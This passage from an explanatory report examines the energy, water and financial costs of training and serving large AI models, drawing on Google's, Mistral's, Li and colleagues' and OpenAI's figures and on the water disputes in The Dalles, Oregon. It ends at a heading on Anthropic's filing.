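These figures don't divide the remainder among experiments, failed runs and data generation. The boundaries between categories can also be unclear. OpenAI's reported accounts list "training" and "research" separately, but Epoch AI combined them because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes them.

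Reinforcement learning is another large unknown. In this stage, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Denain and Wu count it as part of the final run. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that it took between 1 and 30% of the computation used for the underlying model. Reinforcement learning also tends to need more chip-hours for the same arithmetic, because the model has to write out its attempts, which leaves much of a chip's capacity unused.

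Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the electricity used than of the money spent. A rented chip costs the same per hour while engineers restart a failed job, but it draws less power than it would in a final run.

### Spreading training over prompts

If a final training run uses 50 GWh, about a sixth of the Grok 4 estimate, and the model answers one billion prompts a day for a year, the training energy comes to about 0.14 watt-hours per prompt (50 billion watt-hours divided by 365 billion prompts). According to Ostrovsky, ChatGPT had roughly one billion weekly users in June 2026, so they would need to send only about one prompt each per day to reach that volume.

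| Energy to spread | Prompts per day | Time in service | Watt-hours added per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GWh | 1 billion | 1 year | 0.14 |
| 50 GWh | 1 billion | 3 months | 0.55 |
| 50 GWh | 100 million | 1 year | 1.4 |
| 50 GWh | 100 million | 3 months | 5.5 |
| 310 GWh | 1 billion | 1 year | 0.85 |
| 500 GWh | 1 billion | 1 year | 1.4 |

The 310 GWh row uses the Grok 4 estimate. The last row shows the result if the 50 GWh run accounted for only a tenth of all the energy used in development.

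Answering Google's median prompt used 0.24 watt-hours. In the first row, training adds a little over half that amount per prompt, but it adds more than twice that amount if the company replaces the model after three months. If the company also has only a tenth of the users, training uses far more energy per prompt than answering does.

When a model is replaced after three months, its training isn't necessarily wasted, because the next version may build on the same underlying model. In that case, some of the 50 GWh should be counted towards the next version's prompts too. The period over which training energy is spread is partly a convention. Willison quotes a life-cycle study by Mistral that reports the training of one model together with 18 months of use.

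Dividing the energy and money spent on training by the number of prompts also gives a one-line question the same share as an agent's fifty-step task. Dividing by tokens, or by the energy used to answer, would assign more to heavy users. With any of these units, the result is an average share of energy and money that have already been spent.

### Does inference take 90% of the energy?

A common claim is that inference accounts for up to 90% of the energy a model uses over its lifetime. In *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues (2026) put the share at "nearly 90%" and credit a report by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. They cite the report without saying which models AWS examined, over what period, or whether it measured electricity.

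Many of a cloud company's customers run models that someone else trained. If AWS was describing its customers' use of chips, a high figure for inference would reflect the mix of work in its data centres, not how any one model's computing divides between training and inference over its life. Bahi and colleagues make the weaker claim that inference "can rival or exceed" the energy of training.

If a model's training run used 50 GWh, answering prompts would have to use 450 GWh to account for 90% of the total. At one billion prompts a day and 0.24 watt-hours each, that would take just over five years. At Oviedo and colleagues' higher simulated average of 0.73 watt-hours, it would take about 20 months, and in their scenario where a tenth of queries are long, about nine months. A popular model could therefore reach 90% in its lifetime, counting only the final run. If including all the research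 made the training figure ten times as large, even the long-query scenario would take more than seven years.

Inference accounts for a much smaller share of spending at the leading developers. By Epoch AI's estimates, it made up about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 ($1.8 billion out of $6.8 billion), excluding what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

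Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Inference made up at most 58% of expenses, even if salaries and all other non-training costs are counted as inference. In the first half of 2026, serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

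These company accounts have their own bias, because they compare the cost of serving the current model with the cost of developing its successor. If a company spends $1 billion training a model in one year, then $2 billion serving it and $4 billion training its successor in the next, inference is two-thirds of the first model's lifetime cost but only a third of the company's spending in the second year. The bias is probably large now because, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year.

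A split based on spending can also overstate inference's share of energy use. Smith and colleagues assume that inference servers carry much lighter loads on average than training servers. If so, a dollar of inference capacity uses less electricity than a dollar of training capacity.

A few developers also do not represent the whole industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Companies that run finished models without training their own will have a higher share of inference. Under Smith and colleagues' assumptions, inference accounts for about 65% of the power used by all American AI servers in 2024 and 80% by 2030. An inference share of 90% is therefore possible for a heavily used model that stays in service long enough, but it poorly describes the companies building the leading models and is too high for American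 AI servers as a whole.

### Recovering a fixed cost

A training run costs the same however many people use the model. Recovering the estimated $490 million spent training Grok 4 would take $49 each from ten million subscribers, or $490 each from one million. If the final run was a tenth of all research computing, as at OpenAI in 2024, recovering the cost of all that computing would take ten times as much from each subscriber.

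To recover its training costs from users, a company has to charge them more than it costs to answer them, and it has to do so before they leave for a better model. Competition makes this difficult. Because the training money is already spent, a company may cut prices to keep customers even when the lower prices won't recover it.

Investors cover the costs that users' payments don't. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, against revenue of roughly $13 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year*. Long contracts for computing capacity add to investors' risk, because Anthropic would still owe billions of dollars under such contracts if its customers left (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

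A developer that keeps its model's weights private can include some of the cost of training in its prices. If a developer publishes the weights, making the model "open-weight", other companies can run it without having paid to train it, and competition among them pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Unless the licence requires payment, the developer has to recover the cost of training from its own paid service, another part of its business or investors, and users of the other companies' services contribute nothing towards it.

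Publishing the weights can also spread the training energy over many more prompts, although nobody can count the prompts that people run on their own machines. It can also prevent duplicate training. If ten companies adapt one model that took 50 GWh to train, when each would otherwise have trained its own, they avoid using 450 GWh, minus the energy used for adaptation. Adaptation usually takes far less energy than training from scratch. Bahi and colleagues describe one method, LoRA, that cuts the number of trained weights by more than 99%, but they warn that the energy could still add up across many adapted models.

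Knowledge gained from expensive experiments spreads even when a model's weights stay private. Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learns what worked could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. According to Anthropic, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to help train its models. To the extent that these exchanges replaced MiniMax's own research, Anthropic's customers and investors paid for part of the development of MiniMax's models.

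Companies that follow the leaders in this way should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was only slightly higher than OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

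## Water used for cooling and for generating power

Many data centres evaporate water to cool their servers, and the power stations that supply their electricity usually consume even more. Together they use about a millilitre of water for a typical chatbot answer. A data centre can still strain a town's water supply, because it may need most of its water during a few hot weeks, when other customers also use the most.

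### Cooling with and without evaporation

The first stage of cooling takes heat from the servers and loses almost no water, because any liquid coolant normally circulates in a closed loop. The second stage releases the heat outdoors and accounts for most of the water a data centre uses on site.

Data centers commonly use cooling towers, where some of the warm water evaporates and cools the rest, which then goes back to collect more heat. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so operators have to replace it after about 3 to 10 cycles, according to *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023).

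Dry coolers use outside air and consume no water, but they need more electricity, especially in hot weather. Many newer data centres use dry cooling for most of the year and evaporate water only when the air is too warm. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, say these data centres typically evaporate water for 5 to 15% of the year, and for up to 40% in hotter climates.

The term "closed-loop" is confusing because it often describes only the first stage of cooling. Han and colleagues cite a data centre under construction in Indiana, whose owner advertises a closed loop that recirculates the same water. Even so, 8 million gallons a day (about 30 million litres) have been reserved for evaporative cooling at the site in the hottest weather.

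Cooling a data centre without evaporating water uses more electricity. In Nevada, a data centre that mostly avoids evaporative cooling has an average PUE 6.4 to 10.2% higher than another site of the same company that relies on it. The gap is wider on hot days. Another company expects evaporative cooling to cut electricity demand at its new Louisiana data centres by 25 to 35% during summer peaks, though it gave this estimate while seeking water for the project.

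The trade-off may be easing for AI. Liquid-cooled AI servers can run warmer than ordinary ones, so outside air is cool enough for them on more days of the year. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that designs using almost no water on site are already available and cost only slightly more.

### Water taken, water lost and water used elsewhere

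Withdrawal is all the water a user takes, and consumption is the part that does not return to the source. A typical data centre consumes 74% of the water it withdraws, according to the Pacific Institute (2026), a water research organisation. Han and colleagues report that the average for American public water supplies is about 12%, because homes and offices send most of their water back through the sewers.

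The distinction between withdrawing and consuming water matters even more for power stations, many of which take river water for cooling and soon return most of it. Li and colleagues use American averages of 43.8 litres withdrawn and 3.1 litres consumed per kilowatt-hour. They project that AI will withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water worldwide in 2027, a widely quoted range, and consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion, about a tenth as much. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) repeats the larger range as AI's "water footprint", a term that Li and colleagues normally reserve for consumption.

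Estimates of the water consumed per kilowatt-hour of electricity vary, largely because researchers disagree about whether to count evaporation from hydropower reservoirs. ITIF cites a figure of 0.47 gallons, or about 1.8 litres, from two federal sources that exclude hydropower. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory includes it and estimates about 4.5 litres for the plants supplying data centres. Estimates also vary by location, and those that Li and colleagues use range from 1.3 litres in Texas to 9.5 in Washington State.

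Chip factories also use water, mainly to rinse silicon wafers and cool machinery. The Environmental Law Institute's *AI's Cooling Problem* gives a figure of 2.1 to 2.6 gallons (8 to 10 litres) per microchip. An AI chip that draws 500 watts for five years uses about 22,000 kilowatt-hours, and generating that electricity consumes nearly 70,000 litres of water at 3.1 litres per kilowatt-hour. Manufacturing a chip would have to take thousands of times the institute's figure to match that. An AI server contains many chips, some of them very large, so making a server certainly takes more than 10 litres. Li and colleagues think supply-chain water is probably significant, but they leave it out of their estimates for lack of public data.

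### The water behind one prompt

On-site water depends on the energy used by the computers, and power-station water depends on all the electricity the building uses:

water = computing energy × WUE + total electricity × grid water use per kilowatt-hour

Google's median Gemini prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, of which about 0.22 went to the computers. Elsworth and colleagues multiply the computers' share by Google's average water usage effectiveness (WUE) of 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, or 1.15 millilitres per watt-hour. Using the rounded 0.22 gives 0.25 millilitres, but Google's published figure is 0.26 millilitres, about five drops, because it rounds only at the end.

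Google's figure stops there. The table adds power-station water, using three American estimates of the grid's water use.

| Grid water use (litres per kWh) | Power-station water (mL) | Total with cooling (mL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8, without hydropower | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 3.14, used by Li and colleagues | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 4.52, from the Berkeley laboratory | 1.08 | 1.34 |

Google runs data centres in many countries, so American grid averages are only an approximation. Agent prompts consume far more water because they use far more electricity. Hausfather estimated that each of his agent prompts used 150 watt-hours, which at the same rates would consume roughly 0.4 to 0.8 litres of water.

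The formula also shows whether dry cooling saves water overall. Suppose a site with evaporative cooling has a PUE of 1.1 and Google's average WUE. If switching to dry cooling raises the PUE by 6.4 to 10.2%, as in Nevada, each kilowatt-hour of computing needs an extra 0.07 to 0.11 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour, generating that electricity consumes 0.2 to 0.35 litres of water, while the site saves 1.15 litres. In Washington State, generating it would consume 0.7 to 1.1 litres, which cancels most of the saving.

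Training adds to these amounts. Li and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 in Microsoft's American data centres would have evaporated 700,000 litres on site and consumed 5.4 million litres in all. Epoch AI's estimate of the energy used to train Grok 4 is about 240 times the figure for GPT-3. At the same rates of water use per unit of energy, training Grok 4 would have consumed about 1.3 billion litres, although xAI's cooling and power supply may have been quite different.

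### Why published figures range from 0.26 to 45 millilitres

The three best-known estimates describe different models and count different water:

| | Elsworth and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Mistral AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.26 mL | 16.9 mL (US average) | 45 mL |
| Request | Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | Up to 800 words in and 150–300 out, GPT-3 | 400-token answer from Le Chat |
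| Energy for computing | About 0.22 Wh, measured | 4 Wh, assumed | Not stated |
| Cooling water | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power-station water | No | Yes | Yes |
| Making the hardware | No | No | Yes |

Li and colleagues estimate that each answer uses 16.9 millilitres of water, 2.2 for cooling and 14.7 for generating electricity. The estimate ranges from 7.1 millilitres in Ireland to 47.5 in Washington State, which is why they say that a half-litre bottle covers "roughly 10–50" answers. They assumed 4 watt-hours per answer, based on a rough statement in OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, and considered this cautious because tests of other large models had found 10 to 16 watt-hours per request. Later measurements of busy servers suggest that short answers use much less energy.

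Li and colleagues' average for water use per request is 65 times Google's figure. Adding power-station water at their rate raises Google's figure about fourfold, to 1.01 millilitres. The remaining 17-fold gap comes mostly from the difference in energy per request. Google's cooling uses more water per kilowatt-hour than the Microsoft data centres in Li and colleagues' older estimate, which averaged 0.55 litres.

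Mistral's figure is harder to explain. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports a life-cycle study of its model Mistral Large 2, done with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's ecological transition agency and reviewed by two other consultancies. It gives water use as 45 millilitres per answer and 281,000 cubic metres in total for training and 18 months of use. The announcement omits the electricity used per answer. At Li and colleagues' American rates, an answer would need about 11 watt-hours of computing to consume 45 millilitres through cooling and electricity generation alone. Oviedo and colleagues' simulation found a median of 0.31 watt-hours for answers nearly as long. Either Mistral's answers used far more energy than that, or its method counts much more water per unit of electricity or for the hardware.

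Mistral calls the study a first approximation and says it had to estimate the impact of making GPUs because nobody has published a reliable inventory. In *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025), Carbone 4 asks chip companies such as Nvidia for better data. Sam Altman said an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.3 millilitres of water, but did not say what that figure includes.

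Google's study drew objections as soon as it appeared. Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, who co-authored both Li and colleagues' study and Han and colleagues', told The Verge that Google was "hiding the critical information" by leaving out power-station water. According to Calma's *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*, Ren also objected that Google compared its cooling water alone with the top of his team's range, 50 millilitres, which covered both cooling and electricity. He also wanted to know how long the median prompt was, which Google didn't disclose.

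The blogger Andy Masley replied that Google had stated plainly which water it was counting, and that the article never gave readers the corrected total. In *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, he calculated that total as 1.6 millilitres per prompt. This is slightly high because he used 0.3 watt-hours per prompt instead of Google's 0.24. Masley agreed with Ren that the comparison was unfair. Google's study did state clearly which water it counted, but its claim that its estimate was "orders of magnitude" below earlier ones depended partly on counting less water. Even with the missing water added, a median Gemini prompt consumes very little, though the average is probably higher.

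### National totals

American data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons (66 billion litres) of water on site in 2023, three times as much as in 2014. The figures come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, as reported by Legis1, a site that covers Congress. They are still the laboratory's latest, because the 2026 update by Smith and colleagues covers only electricity. According to ITIF, the laboratory estimates that power stations consume about 12 times as much water generating electricity for data centres as the centres consume on site. Leaving hydropower out of the estimate of water consumed per unit of grid electricity would bring the ratio closer to five.

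*Data Centers and Water Use*, a handout from an industry group called the Data Center Coalition, compares the research firm Bluefield's newer estimate of data centers' water use with other uses of water. The handout doesn't distinguish water withdrawn from water consumed.

| Use in the United States | Billion gallons a year |
|---|---|
| Data centres, 2025 | 39 |
| Chip industry | 59 |
| Food and drink industry | 533 |
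| Leaks from water utilities' pipes | 2,500 |

Han and colleagues expect data centres to take 0.6 to 1.1% of the water that public systems withdraw in 2030 if they use as much water per kilowatt-hour as in 2024. Data centres' share of consumption would be higher, at 4 to 7%, because so much of their water evaporates. If water use per kilowatt-hour fell by 10% a year, both shares would drop by about half.

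Comparing data centres' water use with that of food or golf can mislead even when the numbers are right. A hamburger's water footprint includes rain that fell on the fields where the cattle feed grew, and Han and colleagues calculate that less than 2% of the footprint may come from public water systems. Data centres mostly use drinking water from a utility.

National figures also don't account for local water scarcity. The West and Southwest have about 20% of American servers but about 70% of the industry's water footprint when researchers weight it by scarcity, according to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*. All of these totals are based on patchy reporting, because the federal government doesn't collect comprehensive data on data centres' water use and fewer than a third of operators measure their water usage effectiveness (WUE).

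### The hottest day of the year

A water utility has to build treatment works, pumps and pipes large enough for the day of highest demand. What a new customer will take on that day therefore matters more for construction than what it will take over the year. Engineers express the relation with a peaking factor:

peak daily demand = average daily use × peaking factor

For most groups of customers, water use on the peak day is 1.5 to 2.5 times the daily average. Han and colleagues examined utility records and planning documents for data centres and found ratios of roughly 3 to 10, with some higher. A large data centre in Iowa used 4.3 times as much water in its peak month as in an average month. Han and colleagues multiplied this by 1.5, a standard minimum allowance for variation between days, to get a daily ratio of at least 6.45. Data centres served by Prince William Water in Virginia had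 a measured ratio of 10 in 2024.

Cutting a data centre's annual water use can increase the ratio of its peak demand to its average demand. An AI data centre planned in Wisconsin expects to evaporate water for at most 480 hours a year and to average 23,000 gallons a day, but it has asked for 700,000 gallons a day of capacity, about 30 times its average. Its annual use and WUE would be low, but the utility still has to keep all that capacity available. A storage tank can cover a few hours of high demand, but not a month-long heatwave.

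Many water systems have little to spare. Han and colleagues estimate that evaporative cooling for 100 megawatts of computing generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day at its peak, and more in hot climates. In the most recent national survey, from 2006, systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had an average surplus of 0.84 million gallons a day at their treatment plants. Han and colleagues argue that the situation is probably similar or worse today because utilities' unmet need for investment has grown.

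One study projects that data centres will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity between 2024 and 2030 if their water use per kilowatt-hour stays the same, and 227 to 604 million if it falls by 10% a year. New York City's average supply is about 1,000 million gallons a day. Based on 17 water projects, the study values new capacity at $10 million to $40 million per million gallons a day. The total would be $7 billion to $58 billion if water use per kilowatt-hour stays the same, and $2 billion to $24 billion if it falls.

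The projection assumes an average peaking factor of 4.5, and halving that factor would halve the capacity needed and its cost. The total also adds up peaks that occur on different days in different places, and some of the capacity may already exist. Han and colleagues say their valuation is not a forecast of what utilities or data centres will spend.

When a utility can't supply enough water, a data centre may use dry cooling instead, which draws more electricity on hot afternoons, when the grid is also under strain. Water-use statistics then omit the demand that the utility couldn't meet, and the electricity system bears the cost of supplying the extra power.

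### Who pays for new pipes and treatment works

State laws often require large new customers to pay a fair share of the expansion they cause, and several data-centre companies have agreed to pay for all of it. In Leesburg, Virginia, a technology company is paying $25 million for improvements that secure about 0.64 million gallons a day. Another Virginia project will need roughly $300 million of infrastructure to supply up to 8 million gallons a day, and the operator is expected to pay for it. The company building in Louisiana has pledged up to $400 million. *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* (Ren, 2026) uses its sources to identify that company as Amazon.

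Public money plays a larger part in Indiana. The data centre with the "closed-loop" system is in a development district where expanding water and wastewater capacity will cost more than $1 billion, part of it paid by the state. The data centre's 8 million gallons a day is about a third of the new water supply, which won't be fully available until 2031.

In other places, existing customers may pay for upgrades to the water system. In Newton County, Georgia, the developer of a proposed data centre asked for about 6 million gallons of water a day, and a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water". According to reports cited by Han and colleagues, upgrades for industrial demand and other growth could raise local water rates by 33% over two years unless the county finds outside funding. Rates there normally rise by about 2% a year.

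Mahmood (2026) argues in *The Data Center Water Use Hoax*, written for an advocacy group, that AI infrastructure hasn't raised water prices anywhere in America. Newton County's figure doesn't refute this, because it is a projection and includes growth from other causes, but it does show how prices could rise. Not every cluster of data centres burdens its water system. Hillsboro, Oregon, supplies about 14 data-centre sites, which used 111 million gallons in 2025, or 1.76% of the city's demand, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Data Centers Fact Sheet*.

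### The Dalles, Oregon

Another Oregon city has a very different experience. The Dalles has about 16,200 residents and has hosted Google data centres since 2006. Records that the city released, along with later reporting, show how much of its water goes to the company:

| Year | Google's use (million gallons) | Share of the city's water |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 104 | 12% |
| 2021 | 355 | 29% |
| 2024 | 434 | About a third |
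| 2025 | Nearly 550 | Nearly 40% |

The 2025 figures come from OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google's data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026). For 2021, Google (2023) reported consuming almost 275 million gallons, about 80 million less than the city's records show. The two figures are compatible if the city counted all the water it delivered and Google subtracted the water it returned. Using the water saves Google energy, and the company describes its second campus in The Dalles as the most energy-efficient in its fleet.

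In 2021 Google agreed to spend $28.5 million on wells, storage tanks and pumping stations in The Dalles. The city guaranteed the company a certain amount of water each year, and Google also received tax breaks. The works were to add 5 million gallons of daily capacity, some of it for other customers, according to Data Center Dynamics' *The Dalles City Council passes controversial Google data center water deal*. That is less than $6 million for each million gallons of daily capacity, well below the range Han and colleagues found elsewhere.

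Google finished the works in October 2025 and handed them to the city. They include a system that stores treated water underground in the rainy season for use in drier months (Townsend, 2025, *A new water infrastructure project is increasing water security in Oregon*, written for Google). The system and the groundwater rights that Google donated together give the city 100 million gallons a year beyond what the new data centres need, according to the Columbia Gorge News. Google's own use grew by about 115 million gallons in 2025.

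The city plans about $260 million of further water projects over 20 years, including $70 million to enlarge a reservoir in the Mount Hood National Forest. Ehrlich (2026) reports in *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* that revenue from Google, including property taxes, should cover almost a quarter of the cost. Loans and higher water rates will cover the rest. The city's 2024 water plan forecasts that household rates will rise 99% by 2036. Ehrlich's outlet, Oregon Public Broadcasting, first misreported this increase as 7%.

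City officials and Google deny that the reservoir is for Google. The city has had plans to expand it since 1991, and its retired public works director called the reporting "egregiously misleading". Ehrlich (2026), in *The Dalles' mayor called OPB's data center story inaccurate*, cites city documents in response. In 2020, staff told federal regulators that the existing reservoir would be sufficient for at least another ten years. The next year, after Google announced two more data centres, the city presented Google-funded studies that recommended more capacity. Since 2012, the city's population has grown by 12% and Google's water use by 316%.

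Given that timing, Google's growth very likely influenced the plans, but it's unclear how much of the 99% increase Google caused. Some of the money would replace or expand the treatment plant, which residents also use. Google is expected to contribute almost a quarter, which is less than its share of the water, although it may also pay part of the rest through its water bills. Measuring Google's effect would require a version of the water plan without the data centres, which the city hasn't published.

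Residents had to wait even for the basic figures. When The Oregonian asked how much water Google used, the city called the information a trade secret and sued the newspaper to keep it private. The city gave up after 13 months and released ten years of records, according to WaterWatch's *Google's Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show*, a repost of the newspaper's report. Google paid more than $100,000 towards the city's legal fight and covered another $53,000 owed to the organisation that had represented the newspaper. A Google official later told Ehrlich that the company had been protecting the physical security of its sites. After the settlement, the city still refused to say how much water it had promised Google in future, according to Fortune's *Is Google a bad neighbor?*

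## What serving costs the provider, and who covers the losses

A company that runs an AI model pays for chips, networks, buildings, electricity and staff. Chips cost far more than any of the others, and electricity is usually a few per cent of the total.

### The cost of a million tokens

If a server with eight AI chips rents for $24 an hour and generates 5,000 tokens per second across all its users, it produces 18 million tokens an hour at a cost of $1.33 per million. If the server and its share of the building's overhead draw 9.6 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power costs 77 cents an hour, or about 4 cents per million tokens. That is 3% of the total cost, and the rent normally includes it.

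The result depends much more on how busy the server is than on the price of power:

| Change to the example | Cost per million tokens | Electricity's part |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.33 | $0.04 |
| Rent of $16 an hour | $0.89 | $0.04 |
| Electricity at 20 cents per kWh, with the increase added to the rent | $1.40 | $0.11 |
| Average output of 2,500 tokens per second | $2.67 | $0.09 |
| Average output of 500 tokens per second | $13.33 | $0.43 |

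All these figures charge the whole rent to the tokens the server writes, although it also spends time reading prompts.

The inputs are reasonable, but the rent of $3 per chip-hour is somewhat high. It is at the top of the $1.50 to $3 range that Epoch AI used for H100s in its training estimates. Large customers now tend to rent by the megawatt. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, puts recent rentals of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newer generation of chips, near $16 million per megawatt a year. Forkast reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $10 billion over six years for 133 megawatts of the same hardware in Norway, or about $12.5 million per megawatt a year. At those rates, the server in the example would cost roughly $14 to $22 an hour, depending on the contract and on whether the operator reserves enough power for the server's average draw or its maximum. A million tokens would then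 cost $0.76 to $1.24. The cost on Vera Rubin itself should be even lower, because newer chips generate more tokens per kilowatt.

The two-chip server that Luo, Li and colleagues tested generated 1,494 tokens per second with a 27-billion-weight model, which scales to about 6,000 for eight chips. A much larger model would probably be slower on the same equipment. The 8-cent electricity price is the lowest Epoch AI considered.

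### Where the rent goes

Chips and other equipment account for about 80% of a data centre's cost, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Figures from 22V Research are consistent with this. A "powered shell", a building with an electricity supply but no computers, rents for about $2 million per megawatt a year, compared with about $16 million with Vera Rubin systems installed. The extra $14 million has to cover the chips, the network that links them, borrowing costs and the owner's profit.

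Chips lose value as they age and as better ones appear. Accountants record this loss, called depreciation, by spreading the purchase price over the years a company expects to use the equipment. Suppose the server in the example cost $400,000. Over five years, that is $80,000 a year, or 51 cents per million tokens. If better chips make it worthless after three years, the cost rises to 85 cents, an increase of eight times the cost of the electricity.

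When an AI company rents chips from another company, the depreciation appears in the owner's accounts, not the AI company's, and the owner has to recover it through the rent. The owner loses money if the chips lose value faster than expected and the AI company's contract has already ended.

Staff cost a leading AI company more than electricity does, although they add little to the cost of generating one more token. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated OpenAI's costs for the four months from August to December 2025 when GPT-5 was its main model. They put the cost of the computing used to generate answers at $4 billion, and the cost of the staff who ran and supported the products at $1 billion, mostly paid in shares.

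### Why cheap power still matters to a grid

A gigawatt of computing running at full power all year would use $700 million of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting that gigawatt at 22V Research's rate would cost $16 billion. The electricity is about 4% of the rent, but that much electricity would supply roughly 830,000 average American homes.

22V Research infers from a conference call by the chip designer Broadcom that Anthropic will need 10 gigawatts of Broadcom's chips in 2028. Running at full power for a year, those chips would use about 2% as much electricity as the United States used in 2024.

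Because electricity is a small share of the cost, high power prices also do little to discourage a provider from running its servers. In the example, doubling the price of power adds about 3% to the cost of a token. Shutting the server down for an hour when the grid is under strain saves at most 77 cents and wastes more than $23 in rent. A provider with customers waiting will therefore pay a high price for power rather than leave chips idle, unless its contract with the utility requires it to cut back. But the cutbacks Norris and colleagues studied, which would lose 0.25% of a year's computing, would cost only about $530 per server, out of an annual rent of $210,000.

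### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI is a private company and doesn't publish its accounts. In June 2026 the blogger Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, obtained its audited figures, and the Financial Times independently verified them. They appear in Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*:

| Billion dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
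| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver the product it sells. For OpenAI, this is mainly the computing used to generate answers. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting that cost. OpenAI's gross margin was 28% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. For each dollar of revenue in 2025, the company spent 57 cents delivering the service and $1.47 on research.

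OpenAI's net loss for 2025, which is also quoted, was much larger than its operating loss. It was $60.35 billion, or $38.53 billion after OpenAI assigned part of the loss to other owners. Most of the gap between the operating loss and the net loss is a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of investors' rights, including rights to convert their stakes into shares. These rights become more valuable when the company does, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though the company pays nobody. The operating loss excludes this charge, so it is a better guide to what the business costs to run.

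About half of OpenAI's spending went to Microsoft, which is both a supplier and a shareholder. OpenAI paid it $17.2 billion in 2025, including $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for cost of revenue. OpenAI also received $867 million from SoftBank, another shareholder, and $303 million from Microsoft. If all of that was revenue, the two shareholders supplied about 9% of OpenAI's sales.

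### Where the cost of free users appears

The 43% margin is hard to interpret without knowing where OpenAI records the cost of serving free users. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February 2026, of whom 50 million subscribed, according to Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*. Sevilla and colleagues cite reporting by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI spent over $8 billion on inference in 2025, about $4.5 billion of it on paying users, which leaves around $4 billion for free users. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimates that serving 910 million free users costs $2.9 billion a year, or about $3 each.

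PitchBook treats the cost of free users as part of OpenAI's cost of revenue, which would mean that OpenAI's margin already reflects it. A reader commenting at Obsolete quoted an unnamed report that described OpenAI's accounting the same way. Zitron, however, suspects that OpenAI's $5.73 billion of sales and marketing spending includes inference, according to a Chinese summary of his view, Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI“57亿美元销售费用”，比可口可乐还多，可能把毛利率“做高”了*. He finds the figure abnormally high, as it is more than Coca-Cola's yearly marketing budget. Before the accounts leaked, Sevilla and colleagues had also concluded that OpenAI put free users' computing under sales and marketing.

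Some of the figures support Zitron. The research firm Sacra puts OpenAI's 2025 inference costs at $8.4 billion, which is more than the $7.5 billion cost of revenue. Cost of revenue may also include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales, as accounting rules would normally require. At the reported rate of about 20%, that share would be $2.6 billion, leaving $4.9 billion for everything else, close to the $4.5 billion reported for serving paying users alone.

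Microsoft was OpenAI's largest supplier of computing, but it received only $527 million of the sales and marketing budget. This is evidence against that budget including billions of dollars of computing for free answers, because other suppliers would have had to provide most of it. The accounts also weaken one of Sevilla and colleagues' reasons for thinking the budget includes it, which was that sales and marketing had jumped from a reported $300 million in 2024 to $2 billion in the first half of 2025. The audited figure for 2024 is $1.11 billion, so the increase was smaller.

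The published figures don't show where OpenAI recorded the cost of computing for free users, but they limit how much this could change its margin. If OpenAI left $4 billion of that computing out of its cost of revenue, its true gross margin in 2025 was about 12% instead of 43%. Even if all its sales and marketing spending was really for inference, the cost of serving users would have exceeded revenue by only $160 million.

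Advertising now covers some of the cost of serving free users. OpenAI describes its free service as supported by advertising and commerce, and Sacra reports that advertising was bringing in $1 billion a year by August 2026. That is a quarter to a third of what it cost to serve free users in 2025. Paying customers and investors cover the rest.

### Anthropic's filing

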